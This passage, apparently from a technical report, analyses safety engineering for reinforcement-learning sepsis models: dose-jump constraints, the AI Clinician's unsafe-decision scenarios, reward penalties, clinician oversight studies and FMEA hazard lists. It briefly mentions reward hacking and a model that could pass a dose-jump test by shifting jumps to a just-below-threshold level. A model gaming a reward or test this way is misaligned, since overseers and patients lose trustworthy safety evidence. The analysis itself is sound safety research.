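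| Requirement | What it demands | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose are "close to clinician practice" | The model recommends a sharp change |
| R1 | The inputs are sufficient to control sudden changes | The inputs describe the patient too poorly |
| R2 | The reward reflects the desired clinical outcome | The reward is too coarse |
| R3 | The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | The cost function is unsuitable |
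| R4 | Developers tune the training settings on validation data | The settings are poorly tuned |
| R5 | Developers select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis | The training data are unsuitable |

The cost function, or loss, is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible.

R1 to R3 leave a great deal to judgement because they include no test for "sufficient" or "appropriate". Jia and colleagues say the first version of their model satisfied all five lower requirements. It had 47 clinical inputs, a reward based on SOFA and lactate, and a cost function whose only penalty was unrelated to doses. They tested whether the model also met R0, instead of arguing that this followed from the lower requirements, and it failed badly.

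### The test on 2,160 patients

For each of 2,160 patients kept out of training, the team found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive four-hour windows. They counted a change as dangerous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the unit for all the doses below. For comparison, doctors usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0.

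| Policy | Patients with a dangerous change | Share of the time on a vasopressor | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The first column comes from the 2021 paper and the other two from the 2020 paper, which reports 57 patients for the clinicians instead of 60.

After seeing the 35% figure, the team added a penalty to the loss and a new input, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous dose. The new input brought the total back to 48, because the team had earlier removed one that recorded how long treatment had lasted. The number of patients with a dangerous change in dose fell by 77.5%, far too much to be explained by which patients happened to be in the test.

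The test has an important limit: the patients had already been treated. If the model recommended level 4 and the doctor had given nothing, the next window in the record still showed a patient who had received nothing. The model recommended a jump at some point for each of the 170 patients. Nobody knows how many jumps would occur if doctors followed its recommendations, because each dose would change the patient's condition, and therefore the next recommendation.

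### Why the inputs had to change

A constraint on the change in dose involves two numbers, the new dose $d_t$ and the old dose $d_{t-1}$:

$$|d_t - d_{t-1}| \le 0.75.$$

Suppose the inputs describe the patient's present condition but not the previous dose. If two patients have identical readings, but one is on no vasopressor and the other is at level 4, the model has to recommend the same dose for both. Recommending level 4 would suddenly raise the first patient's dose, and recommending level 0 would suddenly stop the second patient's. Only levels 1 to 3 avoid a dangerous change for both, so the model could obey the constraint only by avoiding levels 0 and 4 whenever such a mix of patients is possible. No penalty can solve this, because the network has no information to tell the two patients apart.

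The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this problem easy to miss because it assumes that the future depends only on the current state. That assumption holds only if the state includes everything relevant. If a drug's danger depends on the previous dose, the state has to include that dose.

In 2020 Jia and colleagues said the jumps occur because some models consider only the patient's current state. This explanation fits the model of Raghu and colleagues well, since their published list of inputs contains no vasopressor dose. It fits the retrained version less well, because the 47 inputs listed in Jia's thesis include the maximum vasopressor dose over four hours. If the original policy had that input, the network already received some information about the dose and could perhaps have learned to avoid jumps. But training did not encourage this, because neither the reward nor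 the loss penalised jumps.

### A penalty with no slope

The new loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}},\, 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. The first term makes the network's estimates agree with the rewards in the records. The second, which Raghu and colleagues had already used, discourages extreme estimates. The third is the safety penalty. $V_{\text{change}}$ is the dose the model recommends minus the dose in the previous window, and $\lambda_2$ sets how heavily an excess counts.

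As printed, the safety penalty would probably have no effect on training. The network learns by making small changes to its weights that reduce the loss, so a term affects training only if a small weight change alters its value. The recommended dose comes from an argmax, which picks the action with the highest $Q$. Suppose the previous dose was zero, and $Q$ is 9.0 for level 4 and 8.0 for level 0. The model recommends level 4, whose typical dose is 0.786, and the penalty is $0.036\lambda_2$. If a small weight change lowers 9.0 to 8.99, level 4 still has the highest $Q$ and the penalty stays the same. The penalty changes only when another action overtakes level 4, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the weight changes.

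The developers could get around this by subtracting the penalty from the reward, or by lowering the $Q$ value of the offending action directly. They could also replace the single recommended dose with an average over all dose levels, weighted by their $Q$ values, which would change smoothly as the $Q$ values change. Jia and colleagues write that the term penalises "the output Q-values", which suggests that they may have done something like lowering the $Q$ value directly. But the 2021 paper refers readers to the 2020 paper for the implementation, and the 2020 paper gives the same formula and refers readers to the code online. Neither paper explains how the network learned from the argmax.

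Anyone copying the method cannot tell how much of the fall from 35% to 8% came from the new input and how much from the penalty, because the team reports no model with only one of them. If they trained on the formula exactly as printed, the fall came from the new input and perhaps from chance differences between training runs, not from the penalty.

### What counts as a jump

The model recommends a dose level, not an exact dose, so the team measured changes using the median dose of each level. The medians for levels 0 to 4 are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. With these medians, only a move between levels 0 and 4 exceeds 0.75. A move between levels 1 and 4 falls just below that, at 0.746.

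| Move to level 4 from | Change between medians | Possible change in the actual dose | Counted as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (0) | 0.786 | 0.45 to 1.005 | Yes |
| Level 1 (0.002 to 0.079) | 0.746 | 0.371 to 1.003 | No |
| Level 2 (0.08 to 0.2) | 0.651 | 0.25 to 0.925 | No |
| Level 3 (0.201 to 0.449) | 0.516 | 0.001 to 0.804 | No |

A patient at level 1 is receiving very little of the drug, so if moving a patient from zero to level 4 is dangerous, it is hard to believe that moving one from level 1 to level 4 is safe. The 0.75 limit has no clinical source of its own and is just a convenient number slightly below the largest change that the levels allow. The team had listed the hazard, but they set its limit to fit the model's categories rather than the drug.

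A model trained under this limit could in principle pass the test by replacing each jump from level 0 with one from level 1. That probably didn't happen here, or at least wasn't the main effect. In 2020 Jia and colleagues plotted the largest change for each patient and described the modified recommendations as much smoother overall. But their summary puts all changes from 0 to 0.75 into one "small-medium" group, so it gives no count of near misses. Going by the medians, a limit of 0.5, the level at which doctors start to call a dose high, would have caught every move into level 4.

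The test also cannot distinguish a gradual rise in dose from a sudden one, because the hazard unfolds over minutes and each four-hour window records only the highest vasopressor dose given during it. A nurse who raises the dose in twenty small steps over two hours leaves the same record as one who turns the pump straight up to the top, level 0 followed by level 4. Many of the clinicians' 60 dangerous changes may therefore have been made carefully. The model's 170 could also be less dangerous than they look if nurses spread each change over an hour or two, as they normally would.

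Jia chose four-hour windows because doses can change in that time and because this allowed a direct comparison with the original model. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour windows. When they trained otherwise identical models with windows of one, two, four and eight hours, the one-hour and two-hour versions gave the best and most stable results overall under one of their two training set-ups. They measured estimated survival, not dose jumps, but shorter windows would also make a test for jumps reflect the real hazard more closely.

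### Is 8% close to clinician practice?

Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified model meets R0. This conclusion has some support, because retraining cut the model's excess over the clinicians from 696 patients to 110, a reduction of about 84%. But the modified model's total of 170 patients is still almost three times the clinicians' 60. R0 contains no number, so a team could call any large improvement "close". The stop-sign requirements in AMLAS at least specified 95% of frames. If R0 had set a limit of, say, one and a half times the clinicians' rate, the modified model would have failed and the team would have had to train it again.

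The remaining jumps probably affect the patients least able to tolerate them. Level 4 is mostly for the very sick, and Raghu and colleagues warned against relying on their model for patients with SOFA scores above 15, because the records included so few of them.

The constraint also appears to reduce the reward a policy would earn. The team estimated this reward without treating anyone, using a simulation of how patients change from one window to the next. The original model beat the clinicians by 3.74 points and the modified one by 0.91, a loss of about three-quarters of the advantage. Much of that advantage may never have existed, though. Raghu and colleagues caution that such estimates may be unreliable, because the records don't show what would have happened to patients where a model disagrees with the doctors. Giving up an uncertain gain to avoid a well-understood danger seems worthwhile,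 but we can't tell from these estimates how much better it is.

### Bow-tie diagrams and the safety case

The team summarised its work in two bow-tie diagrams. Each diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the connecting lines show the barriers that should stop a cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to a consequence. The event in one diagram is the model's sharp recommendation. In the other, it is the sudden change in the dose the patient receives, and the sharp recommendation is one of several causes. Another cause is a kinked infusion line, for which the barrier is the alarm on the infusion pump. Nurses going back to the doctor if a dose worries them is also a barrier.

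The diagrams show clearly whether each listed cause has a barrier, but it is much harder to tell from them whether a barrier works. The dose-change penalty is shown as a barrier against an unsuitable cost function, and would be even if it had no effect on training. The team checked the diagrams against the list of 19 causes, so any cause missing from the list is also missing from the diagrams. The list does not explicitly include the five dose levels or the four-hour window, although both determine which jumps the model can make and which the test can detect. "Unsuitable training data" could perhaps be read broadly enough to cover them.

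The safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim is that the risk from giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. This claim is split into narrower claims until each can be supported by evidence. Jia and colleagues complete only the branch for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. They mark the branches for fluids and for the other five hazards as still to be developed, so the argument does not yet establish its top claim.

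Even the completed branch has a weak point in one of its barriers, interpretability, which requires that doctors be able to judge whether the model's advice is sensible. As evidence, the team trained a simpler model to imitate the recommendations and ranked the inputs by importance. SOFA came first, followed by other measures that doctors would expect. But the simpler model predicted only whether a patient should get a vasopressor, not how much. The ranking therefore supports the claim that the model uses reasonable information, but it doesn't help a doctor notice that a recommended dose is twenty times the last one.

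The team describes the analysis as preparation for a pilot study and a randomised trial. It has run neither for this model and does not claim that the model is ready for patients.

### Blocking a jump at run time

A penalty cannot rule out sudden jumps in dose, but a run-time filter that compared each new dose with the last could. Zhang and Mi (2026) measured the effect of such a filter in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, using four constraints from clinical guidelines. Training with the constraints left a violation rate of 22.88%. A filter that checked each action before it took effect reduced this to 0.41% by changing about 21% of the model's decisions.

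A system can obey its safety constraints almost perfectly and still treat sepsis little better than choosing actions at random. The experiment used *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), a simulator built from hospital records to test algorithms, not to guide treatment. In it, choosing actions at random keeps 78% of patients alive, and the best possible policy keeps 88% alive. Zhang and Mi's model reached 78.4% before filtering.

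A filter that limited dose jumps would create another hazard. If it allowed the vasopressor to move only one level per window, it would eliminate jumps between level 0 and level 4, whatever the network had learned. But a patient whose blood pressure collapsed while on no vasopressor would reach level 4 twelve hours later than with an immediate jump. That delay is also on the team's list of hazards, and it could kill the patient. Clinicians presumably made some of their 60 large changes to avoid such a delay.

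A rule for sudden changes therefore needs an exception for emergencies and a test that also penalises too little treatment. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) includes such a measure, which checks whether a sepsis model increases treatment when a patient gets worse. Its model also chooses doses on a continuous scale, so grouping doses into levels cannot hide a jump. However, its safety constraint addresses a different hazard by limiting blood lactate to 8.5 millimoles per litre.

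## The AI Clinician: four dangerous scenarios defined by clinicians

The AI Clinician is another sepsis model, but its safety study started from a different list of hazards. Komorowski, Celi and three colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, published the model in 2018. They trained it on hospital records from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, the database used in the dose-jump study. Like the model in that study, it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

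Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) describe the AI Clinician's method in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. A clustering program sorts each four-hour slice of a patient's stay into one of 750 states by similar measurements. Instead of a neural network, the model has a table of 25 values for each state, each estimating the future reward of one treatment. It recommends the treatment with the highest value, so all patients in the same state get the same advice.

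The model's reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. A dangerous dose therefore counted against the model only if the patients who received it in the records died more often. Imperial College London's 2018 announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the model matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. That figure came from old records, and no doctor had yet treated anyone on the model's advice.

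### Objections and a reply

Jeter and three colleagues published a critique in early 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

One dispute was over how to score a policy that nobody has used. The Imperial team had used weighted importance sampling, which finds recorded patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done and gives their outcomes more weight. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the model and found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that such a policy matches only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than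 doctors gave. Their reply explains the odd result well, but it also means that the method can give a bad policy a high score. It does not show that the patients whose doctors agreed with the AI Clinician were typical.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that the model would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody knows the best time to start these drugs, that most of the recommended doses were low, and that a recent randomised trial had found better control of shock with early treatment. They accepted that this first model could have learned some wrong decisions, and called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

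The critics wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials comparing blood-pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve such readings can worsen survival. That is a good reason not to reward these readings, but a reward without them gives the model no direct signal that a particular dose is dangerous.

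The AI Clinician had one safeguard, which limited it to treatments that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, patients had received the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, it was rarer. The safeguard could also still allow a treatment that was common but wrong.

The basic doubt about the model remains. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that patients died less often when their doses matched the model's, but that this does not show that following the model would help.

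### Scenarios A to D

In 2022 some of the same Imperial researchers worked with safety engineers from York to find out how often the model recommended something plainly dangerous. Their paper, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), followed the principles of AMLAS. The researchers had no expert consensus on treatment and no simulator good enough to explore the limits safely, so they relied on the medical literature and on expert clinicians, who revised the scenarios several times.

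The model controls two drugs, and a patient can get too little or too much of each, so the team wrote four scenarios. They had to define these scenarios using measurements in the database. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

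| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Clinical reason | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Untreated low pressure leads to organ failure and death | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Top vasopressor dose, over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Excessive pressure raises the risk of organ failure, bleeding and stroke | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
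| C | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | The patient probably has too little fluid and gets none | 356 of 661 (about 54%) |
| D | Blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Top fluid dose, over 240 ml an hour | Extra fluid builds up and damages organs | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The original AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors made in scenarios A, B and D. This held when Festor and colleagues raised or lowered the blood-pressure limits, which is reassuring because the limits are debatable. In scenario C, with only 661 cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The test treats every decision as independent, although many come from the same patient, so the other differences are less certain than their p-values indicate.

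The scenarios leave out some dangers that the team knew about, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or with fluid already in the lungs. Festor and colleagues say that a finished system should cover these too. The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, one more than the paper.

### When the limit is wrong

Festor and colleagues call their scenarios "obviously" dangerous, yet doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time. Either intensive-care doctors make an obvious mistake in most such cases, or many of these decisions were not mistakes.

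There is some evidence for the second explanation. The team trained another model to predict which of the doctors' decisions would count as unsafe, then checked which measurements most affected its predictions. In scenario A, the decisions labelled unsafe mainly involved patients with less organ failure and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have knowingly tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Scenario B looked more like a real error. The sicker patients may have needed a high dose at first, and staff may then have left it running by mistake.

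There is no agreed threshold for dangerously low blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional target as above 65, but says a single target for everyone now looks inappropriate. With the limit at 55, leaving a patient untreated counts as safe at 56 but fully unsafe at 54. Raising the limit to 65 would catch more neglected patients but also label more reasonable decisions as errors.

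Another problem is that scenarios C and D depend on central venous pressure, which Festor and colleagues call a poor proxy for how much fluid a patient has. They used it because the data contained no better one. A patient who badly needs fluid can have a central venous pressure of 8, which excludes the case from scenario C.

The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but concedes that some remained in the data. Not raising a dying patient's blood pressure any further is a mistake under scenario A's definition, even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. Such a record can also bias the model, because the death that follows looks like a result of withholding the drug.

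Other patients need high blood pressure. After some brain haemorrhages, the arteries in the brain narrow, and doctors may use vasopressors to push blood through them. In scenario B, correct treatment of such a patient looks the same as a dangerous overdose. These are all misunderstood hazards. The team listed the right dangers, but its definitions also include safe decisions and miss some dangerous ones.

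### A penalty of 30 points

Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points wherever a decision in the training records matched one of the four scenarios. They chose that number by trial and error, and report that it was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. They retrained the model and counted the unsafe decisions again.

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
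|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, but more than half of that improvement was there before retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe decisions, about 6% of the original model's total. In the dose-jump study, retraining cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%. The counts of unsafe decisions come from the training records, whereas Jia and colleagues tested on patients they had kept out of training.

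Like the dose-jump penalty, this one only discourages unsafe actions, and the 750 states probably weaken it further. Suppose that 100 recorded patients in one state received no drugs, and that 20 of them had a blood pressure below 55. Only those 20 records lose 30 points. If $q$ is the share of such records, the value of "no drugs" in that state falls on average by

$$30 \times q = 30 \times 0.2 = 6 \text{ points}.$$

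If "no drugs" was 7 points ahead of the next treatment, the model still recommends it for all 100 patients, including the 20 with dangerously low blood pressure. Raising the penalty to 150 would change the recommendation, but also for the 80 patients who may not need treatment. The remedy is to define separate states for the two groups. Jia and colleagues faced a similar problem when two patients with identical readings were on different doses.

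A hard block at run time would be a mistake while the definitions are this rough, even though software could check the readings and proposed dose that define each of the four scenarios. A block on scenario B would deny a high dose to the brain-haemorrhage patient who needs it. With a penalty, the model can at least learn an exception if the records support one and the states are fine enough to separate such patients from the rest.

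### Two scores on different scales

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 and that of the retrained one at 90. It would be natural to read this as the price of safety, but the two numbers measure different things. The first counts survival alone, and the second also subtracts the penalties. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the second score is

$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = V_{\text{survival}}(\pi) - 30\,N(\pi),$$

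where $N(\pi)$ is the average number of unsafe decisions per patient under policy $\pi$. A drop of 9.5 points is what one unsafe decision for roughly every three patients would cost, with no change at all in survival. It could also hide a real loss of survival, or even a gain. Festor and colleagues explain that the harsher reward should lower the score, but they do not report the retrained policy's value for survival alone, which would settle the matter. Their conclusion that retraining did not harm performance may be true, but these scores cannot establish it.

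The clinicians' policy scored 0 without penalties, far below both. That gap is hard to believe. A score of 99.5 suggests that survival earns about 100 points, which would mean that nearly every patient lives. In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, 12% of patients die even under the best possible policy.

### Two hazard lists for the same treatment

The two sepsis studies are not independent, since Jia and Habli of York worked on both and each study used MIMIC-III. But the models differ, because Jia and colleagues retrained the neural network of Raghu and colleagues, so comparing the violation rates is little help in judging which constraint works better. The hazard lists are easier to compare.

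| Hazard | Dose-jump study | AI Clinician scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor when needed | Listed | A, if fluids are low as well |
| Vasopressor without need | Listed | Only B, at the top dose and high pressure |
| Wrong vasopressor | Listed | Not covered |
| Single dose wrong | Listed | Partly, in B |
| Sudden change of dose | Listed and constrained | Not covered |
| Late vasopressor | Listed | Only as repeated cases of A |
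| Too little or too much fluid | Left for later | C and D |

None of the four scenarios can detect a sudden change of dose, because none includes the previous dose. Scenario D includes only the fluid accumulated so far. If a patient's blood pressure stayed at 70, a policy could alternate between no vasopressor and the top dose at every step, and no decision would match A, B, C or D. The dose-jump limit alone would pass a policy that gave nothing for two days to a patient with a pressure of 45, because the dose would never change. A system would therefore need both kinds of constraint.

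Jia and Habli had published the dose-jump constraint a year earlier, so the York engineers knew about this hazard, but the scenarios still omitted it. The team probably left it out because they framed the search as too little or too much of each drug, and a change between two doses that are each acceptable doesn't fit naturally into either category.

The scenarios also barely address Jeter and colleagues' objection about vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Scenario B covers only the top dose, and only when pressure is above 95. The retrained model recommended more low-dose vasopressors than before, perhaps to avoid leaving low pressure untreated. Some of those extra doses may go to patients with normal pressure who share a state in the model with patients whose pressure is low, and none of the study's counts would reveal this.

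### Judging sequences of actions

A newer York method, AMLAS-RL, addresses the weakness of judging decisions one at a time. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning. They argue that engineers can seldom tell whether one action in one situation is safe, and should examine the whole sequence of steps instead. With this approach, the requirements on the model overlap heavily with those on the system.

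The method keeps the six AMLAS stages but changes what some of them produce. The third stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of fixed datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the model. Developers also record the reward function and watch for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through unintended behaviour. After deployment, they log sequences of actions that led to a failure, instead of the single wrong outputs logged under AMLAS.

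Imrie and colleagues try this on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal at least 60% of the time before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. As in the AI Clinician, the constraints enter training as penalties, 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. (The printed formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest that the code has the sign right.)

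The developers passed the model on after a test of 1,000 missions gave 60.2% success, 7.56% collisions and an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then started 250 missions close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. The separate verification plan revealed a weakness that random starting positions had hidden.

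The example contains the same kind of averaging error that can affect the stop-sign detector. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average. Many missions may have gone over 20 steps even though the average was 15.94. AMLAS-RL also assumes, as AMLAS does, that the system safety requirements it is given are correct. A team that applied it to sepsis would have good reason to look at consecutive doses, but someone would still have to know that a jump between them is dangerous.

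### Doctors as a safeguard against unsafe advice

The AI Clinician only gives advice, so a doctor can refuse a dangerous dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the Imperial group tested how well this safeguard works. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They then asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

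Doctors on their own stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and let about 13 through. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion, which probably would have prevented the harm but did not in the experiment. Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their success came from general distrust. Two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe advice changed their minds when the nurse argued for it.

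These rates are probably higher than they would be in a hospital. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time limit, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. Doctors also find this kind of advice easy to reject. The unsafe advice in scenario A, to give almost nothing, would be harder to reject because doctors in the records did the same in more than half of such cases. The experiment also did not test whether doctors notice a jump in dose, because they made only one decision per patient.

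Explanations did little to help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of these doctors. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but not clearly more at the explanation, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. In an earlier experiment with 86 doctors, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), AI advice shifted doses by about as much with an explanation as without one. Jia and colleagues had counted interpretability among the barriers in their safety case, and these results suggest it is a weak one.

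In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues showed recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Some ignored the advice and some relied on it, but many followed one part and rejected or delayed another. The safety tests don't cover this, because they score each pair of doses together. Suppose the model recommends a low vasopressor dose and no fluid for a patient with a blood pressure of 50. That recommendation passes the test for scenario A. But if the doctor follows the advice to give no fluid and declines the vasopressor, the patient gets neither treatment, which is scenario A.

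Partial acceptance can also be useful. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model on 6,928 recorded patients. Its policy scored better than the doctors' overall, but significantly worse in some kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 physicians. Those who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to it but better. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from 56.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doctors can improve on bad advice, but weaker evidence that the advice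 helps them.

One group in that experiment saw only a list of treatments to avoid, similar to how a safety constraint would appear on a screen. They did worse, at 42.9%, than the group that saw a single recommendation. Physicians chose good treatments less often when the list wrongly included them, so a misunderstood hazard can lead to errors by the doctor as well as the model.

Relying on doctors in this way also burdens them. Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the usual arrangement reduces the doctor to a check on the machine while leaving the doctor legally responsible for the result.

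### From records to the bedside

Imperial College London planned two studies of the AI Clinician in working hospitals. *AI Clinician XP1*, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, was to run the model in "shadow mode" in two NHS trusts. The doctors on duty would not see the recommendations, and off-duty clinicians would review them in batches. The study could show whether clinicians find the advice reasonable for current British patients, but not how patients fare when their doctors follow it.

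The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the model on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. It would test only whether the system can run there, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. Imperial planned to finish the study by June 2023, but the registry record dates from February 2023 and lists the status as "unknown", so it is unclear whether the study began.

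## One antibiotic process analysed twice: how much hazard analyses miss

Each of the two sepsis studies started from a list of hazards that a small team drew up, and the lists differed. Researchers can measure how much such a list leaves out by having two teams analyse the same process separately and comparing the results. Pharmacy researchers did this in 2009 at two large teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust. The process involved no machine learning, but the teams had to identify hazards, and every safety constraint in a learned system depends on that task.

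Two teams each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that nurses give into a vein. Both drugs can damage the kidneys, and gentamicin can also damage hearing, so staff measure the drug's level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and the 14 who took part formed the two teams.

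The teams agreed on the main steps of the process: starting the drug, prescribing it, giving it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Of the 83 different failures they named, about four-fifths were on only one list. Someone who saw only one list would probably have thought it was thorough. The teams' risk scores also differed so much that they would have fixed different failures first.

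### Seven omitted doses

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the teams' work against other evidence. One of the researchers shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks, watched nurses prepare the drugs, and found the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The teams therefore understood the process well, but their lists of what could go wrong at each step were incomplete.

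The trust's incident database showed some of what the teams had missed. After excluding children, dialysis patients and continuous infusions, the researchers found 22 relevant reports about the two drugs that staff had filed between January 2006 and January 2009. Thirteen involved types of failure that at least one team had listed, but the other nine, which were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route into the body, were on neither team's list.

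Omission is one of the standard guidewords, and HAZOP's equivalent is "no". A team that applied either word to the step "give the dose" would have had to ask what happens if nobody gives it. Basic FMEA has no such prompts, so the team has to think of the ways a step can fail on its own. Perhaps omitted doses are so familiar on a ward that nobody thought to mention them.

However, a guideword helps only if the step is on the map. "Omission", for example, prompts a team to consider a missing allergy check only if the map includes that check. The researchers asked the 56 staff who had not taken part to review the results, and three consultants replied. One pointed out that the teams had missed failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

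The database is an incomplete record too. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which incident reports captured only about 6% of the harmful events found in patients' notes. Omitted doses may also be over-represented, because a blank box on a drug chart is easier to notice than a wrong dose. With only 22 reports, the 59% that the teams anticipated could easily have been 40% or 75%. These limits don't excuse the missing entry, because the reports were already in the trust's own database and the teams could have read them before they began.

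### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The number by which FMEA teams rank failures, the risk priority number, is the product of the scores for severity ($S$), probability ($P$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), each usually from 1 to 10:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times P \times D.$$

These scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Multiplying them treats a severity of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the scale only establishes that it is worse.

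An invented example shows how this can change the ranking. Suppose a team scores a rare overdose 9 for severity and 2 for probability, a common delay 4 for severity and 5 for probability, and both 5 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives the delay 100 points and the overdose 90, so the delay ranks first. Another team agrees about everything but words its severity scale a little differently, so it scores the overdose 10 for severity and the delay 3. Both teams rate the overdose as more severe, but the second team ranks it first, by 100 points to 75.

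In another example from Shebl and colleagues, a minor failure that happens often (3, 8, 8) and a serious one that happens rarely (8, 3, 8) both score 192. If the team raises each severity by one point, the minor failure's score rises to 256 and the serious one's only to 216. The scores are also much coarser than they look, since only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur.

The antibiotic teams' scores did not match the incident reports either. Staff had classed every matching incident as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly gave the same failures a severity of 5 to 7. One failure that a team expected every three or four days was "rare" according to the reports. Nobody could therefore confirm the scores, though the teams may still have been right. Staff report few incidents and record what happened, whereas the teams were probably imagining the worst that could happen.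 If a team writes safety constraints only for its top-ranked failures, the wording of a scoring scale could leave a dangerous failure without a constraint.

### Estimating what nobody listed

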